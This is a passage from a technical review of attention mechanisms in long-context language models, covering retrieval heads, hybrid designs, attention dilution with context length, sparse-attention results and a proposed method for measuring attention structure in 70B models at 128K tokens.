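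*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) supports this with a stricter control. In long-context counting tasks, Qwen and Gemma models that reasoned in writing looked up one item at a time. Disabling the heads most involved in these lookups reduced the models' ability to produce the next item more than disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers. The researchers ranked heads separately for each task, so the most important heads may differ between tasks.

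The objection is harder to dismiss for summarising, which neither Lin and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested. In the table of 21 tasks above, summarising scores barely changed when only the low-rank half of the heads kept full attention, but fell from 26.1 to 19.0 when only the high-rank half did. Far-sighted heads therefore help with summaries too. However, the test disabled long-range attention in half of the heads at a time, so it can't show whether the few heads that copy needles matter for summarising.

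### Designs that assign roles in advance

In a standard transformer, every head can attend to the whole text, and training determines which heads do. *DuoAttention* (2024) uses this difference between heads to save memory. For each head in a trained model, it learns a weight that sets the mix between full attention and attention to only the first and most recent tokens. Heads with a high weight on full attention keep the full key-value cache, and the rest become streaming heads, which keep only the first and most recent tokens.

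Many newer models have a similar division by design, with a few full-attention layers among layers that can't look up distant tokens directly. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, list Gemma 4 and MiMo-V2 among models that use sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and OLMo Hybrid use linear attention, whose memory has a fixed size.

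Results from a survey of small all-softmax models can't simply be extrapolated to designs in which only some layers have full attention. If three quarters of the layers have a window of 512 tokens, no head in those layers can be a retrieval head at 128K, whatever the model's size. The share of retrieval heads then depends on whether researchers calculate it as a fraction of all heads or only of those with full attention. Heads in the full-attention layers may also take on roles that training would otherwise have spread across the whole network.

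Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled the attention layers in three hybrid models, RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B and Jamba Mini 1.6, and retrieval accuracy fell to zero. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention layers.

That conclusion is too strong, at least for other hybrids. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), removing only the earliest linear-attention layer cut retrieval accuracy to 5% or less, with every softmax layer intact. The early linear layers preserve each token's identity, and later ones help form the query that determines which entry the softmax heads fetch. A map of the softmax heads alone would show where the model retrieves a fact but not how the linear layers help select it.

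Developers can also choose each head's role individually. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) ranked the heads of Llama 3.2 1B by how much retrieval worsened without each one. It kept the top 20 as attention heads and replaced the other 492 with heads that have a fixed-size memory. In the new model, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 replacements. *HydraHead* (2026) similarly chooses heads by measuring each one's direct effect, and also finds that a small set accounts for almost all of the effect on long-context retrieval.

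In hybrid models, the layers limited to a fixed window influence which heads in the other layers learn to reach far back. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compared hybrids with different window sizes. Retrieval heads began to develop much earlier in training when the windows were small, and the model with a 2,048-token window ended up with noticeably fewer strong retrieval heads. A wide window apparently lets the model do well for longer in training without learning to search the whole text.

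The best design also depends on how the model is trained to handle long texts. Liu and colleagues trained hybrids of 376 million to 1 billion parameters on 4K-token sequences. Sliding-window hybrids initially performed better than linear-attention hybrids on texts longer than those used in training, but the linear-attention hybrids overtook them after further training at 32K. In both types, full attention worked better without position encoding. A minority of full-attention heads gathered relevant tokens from across the text, while most of the other heads focused narrowly and reduced noise.

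### Fewer, wider heads

Head dimension is 128 in the Llama 3 models from 8B to 405B, so comparing them can't show the effect of changing it. Tokui and colleagues varied it in hybrid models with three sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer. They widened the heads in the full-attention layers and reduced the number of heads in proportion, which kept the total number of parameters the same. The table gives averages for the 0.6B models after training at 256K. The RULER scores cover texts of 4K to 256K tokens.

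| Head dimension | Full-attention heads | Retrieval heads | Share | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

In these models, the number of retrieval heads barely changed, while their share of all heads rose almost fourfold. A 70B Llama model differs because it has more heads of the same size, rather than fewer, wider ones. It could have more retrieval heads than an 8B model but a smaller share.

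Wider heads also retrieved better in models with 3 billion parameters, where the RULER scores were 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9 for head dimensions of 128, 256 and 512. Each score comes from one training run, and the 0.6B scores varied considerably between runs, so the advantage of 512 over 128 is more convincing than the small differences between 128 and 256. Performance on short tasks showed no clear trend with head dimension.

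The benefit of wider heads seems to come mainly from the queries and keys. In the 0.6B models, widening only the queries and keys to 512 gave a score of 37.8, while widening only the values gave 31.3, the same as no widening. When Tokui and colleagues froze the attention matrices during long-context training, the average score rose by 7.4 points at a head dimension of 512 but did not rise at 128. The rest of the network had adapted to the longer texts and could make better use of the existing wide heads.

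## How concentrated attention weights stay as the context grows

A retrieval head can find the right passage in a long text and still give it too little weight, because every added token takes a share of the attention. To stay focused on one token as the text grows, a head has to score that token further and further above the rest. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, found that the number of tokens with large weights grows more slowly than the text in 96% of the heads in Llama 3.3 70B. But they found that measurements at 4K tokens don't reliably predict how many tokens it takes to cover most of a head's attention at 128K. No published study seems to report this count separately for a 70B model.

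### How far ahead one token must score

The arithmetic is the same as for an attention sink. If one relevant token scores g higher than each of its n − 1 rivals, which all have the same score, its weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)).

For a weight of 0.9, the lead g must be log(9(n − 1)), where log is the natural logarithm.

| Context length | Lead needed for 90% | Weight if the lead stays as it was at 1,024 |
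|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 9.1 | 90% |
| 32,768 | 12.6 | 22% |
| 131,072 | 14.0 | 6.6% |

Doubling the length of the text raises the required lead by 0.69. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so at a given length, a head in a 70B model needs the same lead as a head in a 1B model. Training might give the larger model's heads bigger leads, but that would have to be measured.

### Why bounded scores cannot stay sharp

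*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, every attention weight must shrink towards zero as the text grows. Each token starts as one of finitely many vectors. The layers are continuous functions and attention only averages vectors, so token vectors stay within a fixed limit however long the text is. Queries and keys are therefore limited too, and so is the spread δ between a head's highest and lowest scores. No weight can exceed e^δ / n, where n is the number of tokens the head attends over.

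The proof assumes that the head can attend to the whole text and that the softmax temperature, a number that divides the scores, is fixed and above zero. Rotary position encoding doesn't affect the argument, because it leaves the lengths of the query and key vectors unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover heads that attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens, or designs that multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the text's length.

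The theorem also doesn't establish whether 131,072 tokens is long enough for the effect to matter. That depends on the spread, which Veličković and colleagues measured on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 across those of Gemma 7B. With a spread of 5.8, no token can get more than about 8% of the attention at 4,000 tokens, or 0.3% at 131,072.

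The widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, which would allow a head to keep 90% of its attention on one token in a text of up to about 290,000 tokens. The widest in Gemma 7B was 32.7, which would allow the same in a text of trillions of tokens. A few heads could therefore keep their attention concentrated at 128K tokens even if the average head could not. The larger model had a wider maximum spread but almost the same average, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Spreads may also be wider in longer texts, which have more chances to contain an unusually high or low score.

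In a small experiment, researchers trained a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head focused sharply on the right item in sets of that size, but its attention spread out as the number of items kept doubling. Setting the temperature to zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring item, but this would make mistakes worse because the wrong item sometimes scores highest in larger sets.

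### Multiplying scores by a factor that grows with length

Some developers counter this effect by multiplying the scores by a factor that depends on the number of tokens, n. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists four such methods. Three of them, including the one in the original Qwen models, use a factor proportional to log n. The fourth, YaRN, uses (log n)².

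To find out which growth rate is right, Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified layer in which each token's vector serves as its query, key and value. All vectors are rescaled to length one, and every pair has the same cosine similarity ρ, so a token's score is 1 with itself and ρ with any other token. Multiplying by a factor of γ log n makes the gap between these scores γ(1 − ρ) log n, and the formula above then gives the token's weight on itself. These are the weights when ρ is 0.5.

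| Factor | 1,024 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 13.9 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 log n | 15% | 5% |
| 2 log n | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 log n | 85% | 95% |

The behaviour changes at γ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 in this example. Below this value, each token eventually spreads its attention almost evenly, so all tokens receive nearly the same output and become hard to tell apart, and almost no training signal passes through the attention step. Above it, each token attends only to itself, and the layer does nothing useful. The paper calls this change a phase transition because it becomes abrupt as n grows.

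Real tokens aren't all equally similar. Equal angles between all pairs would require at least as many dimensions as tokens, which is impossible at 128K tokens. The paper therefore also analyses similarities that vary within a range. This gives two thresholds, and under some further assumptions, a token between them attends to a small group of relevant tokens. The critical factor is still proportional to log n.

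Other assumptions about the scores give other growth rates. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* treats the scores as correlated Gaussian numbers and finds a critical factor proportional to √log n. A follow-up, *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026), places the keys at random on a sphere in d dimensions and studies the ones nearest to a fixed query. As the text grows, more keys fall close to the query by chance, so the critical factor needed to separate them grows in proportion to n^(2/(d − 1)).

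Well below this factor, attention spreads over more and more nearby keys as the context grows, while well above it the nearest key gets all the weight. At the critical scale, a few of the nearest keys share most of the weight, in proportions that vary randomly from one text to another.

| Assumption about the scores | Critical factor | Growth from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated Gaussian scores | √log n | 1.3 times |
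| Nearly equal similarities | log n | 1.7 times |
| Random keys in 128 dimensions | n^(2/127) | 1.08 times |
| Random keys in 10 dimensions | n^(2/9) | 2.9 times |

Bruno and colleagues argue that these results don't contradict one another, because each describes a different arrangement of competing scores. For keys, the factor a head needs depends on how many dimensions they occupy near the query, which nobody seems to have measured at 128K in a 70B model. The figure for 128 dimensions is also only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that some keys lie very close to the query. Among 131,072 random keys in 128 dimensions, the nearest is typically about 68 degrees away.

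A standard transformer such as Llama 3.1 70B divides its attention scores by the same number at every context length, so its heads can stay equally sharp at 128K tokens only if their queries and keys produce larger gaps between the top scores and the rest.

### Entropy in models trained on short and long texts

The entropy of a head's attention is −Σ p log p, where p is the weight on each token. A head that attends equally to m tokens has entropy log m, so an increase of 0.69 corresponds to attending to twice as many tokens.

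*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how entropy changes for the same query tokens as the context grows. The models have 345 million parameters and were trained on 8K tokens at a time. Those in the table all use a position encoding called HoPE, which rotates only the fast pairs of entries. NSA and HiLS are forms of sparse attention in which each query selects a fixed number of text blocks.

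| Design | Change at 16K | Change at 32K | Change at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0.71 | 1.66 | 2.64 |
| Full attention with log scaling | 0.36 | 0.85 | 1.31 |
| NSA | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| HiLS | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If a head always attended to the same fraction of the text, its entropy would rise by 2.08 between 8K and 64K tokens. Entropy in the full-attention model changed by more than that, which suggests that its heads spread their attention over a larger fraction of the text. However, the table gives average absolute changes, so falls in entropy count the same as rises. Multiplying the queries by a factor based on log n, without retraining, halved the change.

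Stable entropy didn't guarantee that a model found the right text. On a test with one hidden fact, NSA scored 25% at 32K and 9% at 128K, while HiLS scored 100% at both lengths. As the text grew, NSA became much less likely to rank the block containing the fact first. Tokui and colleagues measured entropy at 32K and 64K in their study of head dimension, and they also caution that low entropy doesn't show whether a head attends to relevant tokens.

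Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to the number of tokens. When Hu and colleagues gave HiLS ordinary rotary encoding, its entropy changed by 2.37 at 16K, compared with 0.10 for HoPE. The rotary version found none of the hidden facts, probably in large part because slow rotary pairs reach angles at 16K that never occurred in training at 8K. In a full-attention model with rotary encoding, adjusting the rotation speeds and temperature raised accuracy at 16K from zero to 99%.

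These models were processing texts longer than any they had trained on, whereas Llama 3.1 70B trained on contexts of up to 128K tokens. That difference probably matters, because in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy at every length tested, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Training on long texts can apparently make heads concentrate more, which would offset some of the dilution.

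### Coverage is different from counting large weights

The coverage budget is the smallest number of tokens that together hold a given share of a row's attention weight. In the earlier example, "sat" gave 0.665 of its attention to "cat", 0.245 to "the" and 0.090 to itself. The first two weights add up to 0.910, so the coverage budget at 90% is two tokens.

Another way to describe concentration, used by Yang and Li, is to count the weights above a tenth of the largest one in their row. In the example, the largest weight is 0.665, so the threshold is about 0.067 and all three tokens pass. In a long text, the count can be far smaller than the coverage budget, because thousands of small weights can add up to most of the attention.

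For independent Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ, the share of tokens needed for 90% coverage in a long text is

Φ(1.28 − σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x. With standard Gaussian scores, σ is 1 and the share is 61%. The table gives approximate values for 131,072 tokens.

| Standard deviation of the scores | Weights above a tenth of the largest | Tokens needed for 90% coverage |
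|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 80,000 (61%) |
| 2 | 75 | 31,000 (24%) |
| 3 | 18 | 5,600 (4%) |

A picture of the attention in the last row would show about 18 bright spots, but they would hold only a small part of the weight.

Yang and Li also prove when a coverage budget can stay fixed as the text grows. The result depends on the gap between the top score and the j-th highest score. If this gap grows faster than log j at every rank, a fixed number of tokens is enough at any length. If it grows more slowly, the budget must grow with the text. For example, if the gap is 2 log j, the weights are proportional to 1/j², and six tokens hold 90% of the attention at both 1,024 and 131,072 tokens. If the gap is 0.5 log j, the weights are proportional to 1/√j, and reaching 90% takes about 81% of the tokens, which is 830 at the shorter length and 106,000 at the longer one.

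The condition has to hold at every rank, including the many low-scoring tokens that a short text doesn't contain. A head can therefore appear to have a small, fixed budget when tested on a short text, even if it does not.

Attention sinks make coverage budgets harder to interpret. If a head gives the first token 92% of its attention, its coverage budget at 90% is one token, however it distributes the remaining 8%. Strong sinks are very common in Llama 3.1 70B, at least on short texts, so a low median budget in that model could be mostly due to them.

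### Predicting the 128K budget from 4K

Yang and Li tested whether a profile measured on short texts could predict the coverage budget on long ones. They fitted a two-parameter curve to the gaps between ranked scores at 4K tokens, then used it to predict the budget at 128K without refitting. The prediction differed from the measured budget by more than a factor of 1.5, the limit they had set in advance for success.

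This seems to be the most direct published test of whether attention structure measured in a short context carries over to a long one. The researchers collected profiles from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B, gpt-oss-20B and Mistral 7B, at lengths between 4K and 128K. Before combining the results, they sorted the heads into three types: those that mostly attend to the first tokens, those that concentrate on a few other tokens, and those that spread their attention broadly. All the text came from Wikipedia.

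The published result is a median in which every model counts equally, with no separate figure for the 70B model or for individual heads. The prediction could therefore have worked well for some models or heads and badly for others. Code, conversations or collections of unrelated documents might also give different results.

The prediction may have failed because the heads behaved differently at 128K, or because the curve described them poorly to begin with. At a fixed length, the curve described the ranked scores better than a shuffled control in every model except gpt-oss-20B, one of six tested. The researchers measured one of the other five, Gemma 2 9B, only at 4K. Even a curve that fits well at 4K covers only the first 4,096 ranks, and the prediction extends it to 131,072.

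Yang and Li attribute the miss to changes in the largest weight, which can fall as the text grows even when the number of large weights stays small. This agrees with the arithmetic above. A head can keep giving its largest weights to the same few tokens while a growing share of its total attention goes to the rest of the text.

The text became 32 times as long, so if the budget had grown in proportion, a prediction that was wrong by a factor of 1.6 would still capture most of the change. An error by a factor of 10 would make the short profile nearly useless. The result shows that the 4K curve can't be used to set an accurate budget at 128K, but some of a head's behaviour may still carry over.

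### Large weights in a 70B model

In the same study, Yang and Li directly measured attention weights in a 70B model, but their measure was the number of large weights. For each head, they tested whether this number grew more slowly than the length of the text.

| Model | Heads with slower growth than the text |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.6% |
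| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% |

Almost all heads pass at both sizes, so this pattern persists at 70B. The pattern is weak, though, because random scores would also pass. With standard Gaussian scores, the typical count would rise from about 410 at 4,096 tokens to 2,300 at 131,072, less than a sixfold increase in a text 32 times as long.

The counts themselves are more informative. Heads that focus on the first token or a few others typically have 1 to 7 large weights. Heads in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20B, more of which attend broadly, have 12 to 19 at the longest contexts. Both ranges are far below the 2,300 expected from standard Gaussian scores. But a sink can produce a low count by itself. If the first token gets 80% of the attention, another token needs more than 8% to count as large, and at most two can have that much. Yang and Li found many heads of this type in the Llama models.

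The 70B model also has a larger share of heads that fail the test, about 200 of 5,120, compared with about 11 of 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference is larger than the margins of error. These heads may spread their attention more widely as the text grows, or their counts may have been too noisy to classify them. The study doesn't identify what they do.

Yang and Li tracked coverage in much smaller models during training. In a tiny model trained on real books, the median share of tokens needed to reach the coverage target fell from 67% to 30%. The share also fell when they shuffled the text, although the model then learned almost nothing about predicting the next token. Concentrated attention alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned something useful.

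### How much attention a model can do without

Researchers have more often tested large models at long context by skipping part of the attention and measuring how well the model still performs. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine models from three families: Qwen2.5 at 7B to 72B, Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, and Gemma 3 at 4B to 27B. It tested six methods of choosing what to keep without retraining the model, on nine tasks with 16K to 128K tokens. Some methods work while the model processes the prompt and others while it generates the answer.

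The models tolerated reduced attention better as the context grew. When the methods kept a twentieth of the attention, the models lost 33% of their original performance at 16K tokens, 26% at 32K and 20% at 64K. The absolute loss also shrank, and the trend held in all three families.

This doesn't necessarily mean that attention becomes more concentrated in longer texts, because a fixed fraction of a longer text contains more tokens. A twentieth of 16,384 tokens is 819, while a twentieth of 65,536 is 3,277. If a question depends on a few hundred tokens, the larger set can more easily include them. The result is consistent with the number of tokens needed growing more slowly than the text, but it doesn't measure that number.

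The evidence at 128K is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite. The Gemma models scored close to zero at that length even with full attention, so the researchers tested them only up to 64K. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only Qwen2.5, reports results for Quest, a method that selects small blocks of text for each token the model generates. When Quest kept a twentieth of the attention, the 7B model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.24 at 32K and from 0.29 to 0.06 at 128K. The 32B and 72B models lost less than 0.05 at either length.

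Model size had no clear overall effect in the expanded study, because it had opposite effects on easy and hard tasks. The table shows how much performance two Qwen2.5 models lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the methods kept 5% of the attention.

| Model | Loss on easy tasks | Loss on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The easy tasks are retrieval tasks that every Qwen2.5 model can do almost perfectly with full attention. The hard ones require a model to follow chains of variables or check every chapter of a story. Nawrot and colleagues suggest that skipping attention reduces a model's effective capacity. The 72B model has spare capacity on easy tasks but needs all of it on hard ones. The 7B model does poorly on hard tasks even with full attention, so its score has less room to fall. Its score also fell by a smaller proportion, but some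 of that score may come from guessing, which skipping attention wouldn't affect.

Averages understate how much the results depended on the task. Models answering a single question about one document kept their full accuracy with a twentieth of the attention, but most methods did substantially worse with 16 questions about a long story. In the earlier version, nearly every combination of model, length and method had at least one task on which performance dropped significantly before the method had cut attention to a fifth.

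### Why task accuracy is indirect evidence

These experiments test a model, a task and a selection method together. On the variable-tracking task, one method stayed close to full performance when it kept a fifth to a tenth of the attention, but others got much worse when they kept a third. The models' original attention patterns were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how well each method chose what to keep.

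Even with a perfect choice, losing attention weight doesn't translate directly into a worse output. Suppose a method keeps tokens that hold a share p of the weight and rescales their weights to sum to one. Yang and Li show that the head's output then changes by

(1 − p) × (average of the kept values − average of the dropped values),

where both averages use the attention weights. If the two averages are the same, dropping half of the attention changes nothing. If they are far apart, dropping 10% can matter. Dropping tokens can even help, because it removes noise from irrelevant text. Yang and Li demonstrated this in an artificial retrieval task, though their theory didn't predict when it would happen on real ones.

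A method can also capture most of the attention and still miss the tokens that a task needs. *The Sparse Frontier* tested FlexPrefill, which keeps as many tokens as it takes to reach a set share of the attention, and found that it did no better than a simpler method that gave every head the same budget. The researchers suggest that a few tokens with very high attention, such as sinks, can be enough to reach that share while useful information remains in the many tokens with small weights.

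A test can also be too insensitive to detect the loss. Yang and Li ran Llama 3.1 8B with half of its key-value cache, keeping only the first four tokens and the most recent ones. On RULER at 32K tokens, this lowered its score from 83.3 to 45.7. On LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts cut to 32K tokens, it scored 26.4%, compared with 26.6% with the full cache. These questions have four options, so the model was close to chance even with the full cache, and removing half of the cache could hardly lower its score.

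## How to test a 70-billion-parameter model at 128K tokens

No published study seems to report how many dimensions a 70B model's attention scores use at 128K tokens, or how widely its attention patterns spread. Researchers could make these measurements on one machine with eight GPUs, probably within a day. It would be harder to choose comparisons that separate the effects of model size, context length and design.

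### Exact singular values without the full score table

With 131,072 tokens, one head's score table has 17 billion entries and takes up 69 GB at 32 bits per entry. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so the tables for a single text would take up about 350 TB.

Nobody needs to build these tables. Because centring the scores is equivalent to centring the keys, the row-centred score matrix is

Q K_cᵀ / √d_h,

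where Q contains the head's queries and K_c its centred keys, with one row per token. Both have 131,072 rows but only 128 columns. The QR factorisation rewrites a tall, thin table like this as a table of the same shape, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one, multiplied by a small square table. Three steps then give the exact singular values and patterns:

1. Factorise Q into UR and K_c into VT, where R and T are the small tables, with 128 rows and 128 columns.
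2. Compute R Tᵀ / √d_h, which also has 128 rows and columns, and find its singular value decomposition, XΣYᵀ.
3. Read off the results. Σ contains the singular values of the full score table, the columns of UX are its row patterns, and the columns of VY are its column patterns.

This works because the full table equals U (R Tᵀ / √d_h) Vᵀ, and multiplying by U or V changes neither lengths nor angles. In the earlier example with a head dimension of 1, the queries were −1, 2 and 1, and the centred keys were 0, 1 and −1. The query column has length √6 and the key column has length √2, so the only singular value is √6 × √2 = √12. Its square, 12, equals the sum of the squares of the nine centred scores.

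The number of operations grows in proportion to L × d_h², which is about 2 billion for one head at 128K tokens. Decomposing the full table directly would take on the order of L³ operations, about a million times as many.

*KQ-SVD* (Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau, 2025) uses nearly the same calculation to compress the key-value cache. The paper applies it to models of up to 13 billion parameters, on key tables with 262,144 rows, twice as many as a 128K context would give. This shows that the calculation is practical at that size, but it does not test a long context, because each table joins the keys of 128 separate texts of 2,048 tokens.

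*AttSVD* (Abdali, Ko and Cameron, 2026) uses a related method that comes closer to the missing measurement. It multiplies each prompt's keys by the square root of QᵀQ, which gives a matrix with the same singular values as QKᵀ. In Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters and a head dimension of 128, about 65 components held 99.7% of the variance on a set of long-document tasks. This count isn't comparable with Lee's counts for small models because *AttSVD* doesn't centre the keys, takes the queries from only a short stretch of each prompt, and by default uses the largest rank among a layer's heads.

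The three-step method includes the scores that the causal mask hides. The causal version of the table isn't a product of two thin tables, so it needs a different method. With running sums over the keys, researchers can multiply the causal table by any vector in about L × d_h operations, and standard iterative methods can find the strongest components from these products alone. Running sums also give the table's total variance, so researchers could calculate each component's share. They should report both versions, because only the causal one is limited to scores that affect the model's output.

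### Memory and running time

| Item for Llama 3.1 70B at 131,072 tokens | Size |
|---|---|
| Model weights, 16-bit | 140 GB |
| Keys of all layers, 16-bit | 21 GB |
| Queries of one layer, 16-bit | 2 GB |
| One head's queries and keys, 32-bit | 0.13 GB |
| One head's full score table, 32-bit | 69 GB |

The queries of all 80 layers would take up 172 GB, but researchers can analyse one layer at a time and then discard its queries. Computing key incoherence (μ_K) requires only the lengths of the keys.

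Attention weights need a different method, because softmax breaks the product structure. Researchers can compute every weight exactly for a sample of 1,000 queries, which takes 0.5 GB per head at 32 bits. Each row then gives an exact entropy, coverage budget and share of attention on the first token, and only the average over rows is an estimate. If the rows were independent, a proportion estimated from 1,000 rows would have a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Neighbouring tokens often attend to similar positions, so the sample should be spread out. It should also come from near the end of the text, since a query halfway through can attend to only half of it.

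Running the 70B model once on 131,072 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, and decomposing the scores of all 5,120 heads adds less than 1%. A hundred texts of that length would take about three GPU-hours at 40% of an H100 GPU's peak speed. Real software would be slower, but even a tenfold slowdown would bring the total to only about 30 GPU-hours.

### Reading queries and keys from a large model

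If the test takes this little computation, software is probably part of the reason for the lack of results. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. Stronger open models were available, so the paper suggests that engineering difficulties are partly to blame. It considers models of up to 70 billion parameters manageable for laboratories with 80 GB GPUs.

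Their tool, nnsight, lets researchers read or change any internal value while a model runs, and its developers released version 0.8.4 in November 2026. It works on a researcher's own machine or through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs large models remotely. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the available models, and NDIF offers to load others on request, including training checkpoints. Remote users can avoid downloading nearly 200 GB of queries and keys by running the decomposition on the server and downloading only the singular values, which take up less than 3 MB for all 5,120 heads.

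At 128K tokens, researchers should save the queries and keys after rotary encoding instead of the attention weights. Fast attention software never stores the full table of weights, and forcing it to do so would take 2.2 terabytes per layer at 16 bits.

*vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for the fast inference program vLLM, has run models with up to a trillion parameters across several machines. It reads only the residual stream, but researchers could in principle compute a layer's queries and keys from this by applying the layer's normalisation, multiplying by its query and key matrices, and rotating the results. Alternatively, they could add code to capture the queries and keys directly. The plugin captures data from only one GPU, but vLLM can divide a layer's heads among several, so the added code would have to run on every GPU.

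Even the largest Llama model can run on one rented machine. The post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* describes doing this with eight H100s and 8-bit weights. A study that runs the 405B model this way should also run the 70B model at both 8 and 16 bits to check whether rounding the weights affects the results.

### A grid of sizes and lengths

The study needs at least four measurements, one for each combination of model size (small or large) and context length (short or long). Suppose the median effective ranks were as follows (these numbers are invented).

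| Model | 1,024 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 15 | 40 |
| 70B | 17 | 60 |

At 1,024 tokens, the 8B model needs 15 components and the 70B model needs 17. At 128K tokens, the 8B model needs 40. If the effects of size and length were additive, the 70B model would need 42 components at 128K. It needs 60, so 18 of them appear only when a large model processes a long text. Measuring only the 8B model at 1,024 tokens and the 70B model at 128K would show the rise from 15 to 60, but not how much of it came from size, length or their combination.

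Intermediate lengths of 8,192 and 32,768 tokens would show whether a change levels off or continues. Each shorter input should be the end of the longest one, with the shortest being its last 1,024 tokens. The same tokens can then serve as queries at every length, and only the amount of text before them changes. Each input should begin with the usual start marker, because removing it can eliminate the attention sink.

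### Which models to compare

The models in each of the main candidate pairs differ in something besides size. The Pythia models come closer to differing only in size, but the largest has 12 billion parameters and their context length is limited to 2,048 tokens.

| Pair | Shared features | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Head dimension 128, similar training | 4 and 8 query heads per key head |
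| Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | Head dimension 128, similar training | 8 and 16 query heads per key head |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | 4 query heads per key head | Head dimension 64 and 128; distillation |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | Head dimension 128 | 7 and 8 query heads per key head |

Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are the best starting point, because both accept 128K tokens and researchers have measured several of their properties. Qwen2.5 is a useful second family, since its 7B and 72B models share each key among almost the same number of query heads. But Qwen2.5 relies on YaRN to read 128K tokens. YaRN changes the rotation speeds and multiplies the attention scores by a constant, so researchers should use the same YaRN setting at every length.

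Llama 3.2 1B is less suitable because it has smaller heads and was trained partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of larger ones. Distillation might make its attention resemble theirs. Hybrid models need a separate study that compares only their full-attention layers.

The fully open Apertus family has 8B and 70B versions with intermediate checkpoints, which would let researchers track attention during training. However, these models accept at most 65,536 tokens.

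Long-context training also varies between families. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), most developers extend the context in two stages, usually to 32K and then to 128K tokens, while Meta used six for Llama 3. The amount of training text ranges from 20 billion to 800 billion tokens. *Instella* (2025) describes a small open model extended to 128K with public data. Comparing its weights before and after the extension could isolate the effect of this training. At 70B, researchers could compare Llama 3, which has an 8K window, with Llama 3.1 on the same short texts, but Meta may have changed other parts of the training.

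### What matched 7B models can show

For *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This set is much better suited to separating design from other influences, because every model saw the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, followed by 10 billion tokens of long-context training at 64K. The models differ in how many query heads share a key head, whether some layers have a limited attention window, how they normalise vectors, and whether early training used 4K or 8K contexts.

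These choices had large effects. On HELMET, a collection of long-context tests, scores at 32K tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Among models with otherwise Llama-like designs, those with 4, 8, 16 and 32 key-value heads per layer scored 49.1, 52.4, 56.4 and 54.4, respectively. The drop from 16 to 32 heads may be noise, since these models also started from different random weights.

QK norm, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the dot product, had the strongest influence of any single factor. Models with it had higher attention entropy and weaker sinks at the start of the text. Apertus and Qwen3 use QK norm, but Llama 3 does not, so a difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 70B could come from normalisation rather than size.

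QK norm also makes key incoherence harder to interpret. In Qwen3, it rescales each head's keys separately and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If all the factors in a head were equal, every key would have the same length and μ_K would be exactly 1, whatever the model had learned. A low μ_K in such a model is therefore partly a result of the normalization.

OlmPool can also show how much results vary by chance, because it includes four pairs of models that differ only in their random starting weights. On long-context tests, the starting weights changed scores by up to 17% of the range across all the models. Bertsch and colleagues don't report the corresponding variation in attention statistics, but anyone could measure it from the released weights. If effective rank differed as much between two 7B models with different starting weights as between an 8B and a 70B model, the gap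 between the 8B and 70B models would be weak evidence of an effect of size.

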